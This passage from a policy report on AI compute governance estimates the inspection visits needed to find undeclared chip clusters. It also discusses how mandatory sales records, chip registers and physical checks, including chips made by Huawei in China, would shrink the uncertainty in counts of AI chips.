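Here N is the number of candidate sites, S is the number that actually hold undeclared chips, and g is the desired chance of finding at least one. In one of Parshall's cases, 131 of about 235,000 candidate sites hold undeclared chips. A 95% chance of finding at least one takes about 5,300 visits, or 2,650 a year for two years. For comparison, American workplace-safety inspectors make around 30,000 visits a year. The formula assumes that an inspector who reaches a site with undeclared chips always recognises it. If inspectors recognised such sites only half the time, the number of visits needed would double.

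Finding an undeclared cluster would not show what it was being used for, but simulations in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) suggest that patterns in power use may help distinguish training from inference.

### What registers and sales records would change

Mandatory sales records would remove the largest errors from the production-side estimates. If every chip maker had to report how many chips of each model it sold and to whom, analysts would no longer have to guess Nvidia's average price or Broadcom's profit margin. For example, one number in Amazon's announcement about Trainium2 corrected Epoch AI's estimate by 1.1 million chips.

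*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes such a system at the international level. Manufacturers would report their output, technical specifications, sales and destinations to a central body. Inspectors would compare the reports with factory logs, customs documents and large buyers' records, and would conduct some audits without warning.

Sales records alone would not show where many chips went after a server builder sold them on. A register would identify each chip individually and track it from the factory to its destruction. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares this with the accounting that inspectors use for nuclear material, and rates registers as feasible in the near term.

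With a register, the remainder would become a list of particular chips that somebody has to show to inspectors. Errors in 0.5% of the entries for 20 million chips would still leave 100,000 chips in doubt, as many as in the example cluster. But inspectors could ask the last recorded owner about each one, which they can't do when the error is in an average price.

The entries would also need physical checks, since a register only records where a chip is supposed to be. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors count the chips at declared sites and install cameras to make sure none leave. This needs no new technology, but governments would have to let the inspectors in.

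*The Closing Window* (2026) judges that tracking new production is considerably easier than tracking chips already distributed. If a register started at the end of 2026 and sales kept growing 2.5-fold a year, unregistered chips sold before then would make up 40% of all computing power sold to date after one year and 16% after two. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) expects a census of existing chips, based on chip makers' records and any government registers. It suggests that this could reduce unaccounted compute to a level comparable with other marginal sources, such as consumer chips.

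A register would also have to include China. MIRI's draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), calls monitoring existing production "quite feasible" but notes that China has its own emerging supply chain. Outside estimates of the computing power Huawei added in 2025 differ by about 160,000 H100e. If Huawei stayed out of the register, that gap alone would exceed the computing power of a cluster of 100,000 H100s.
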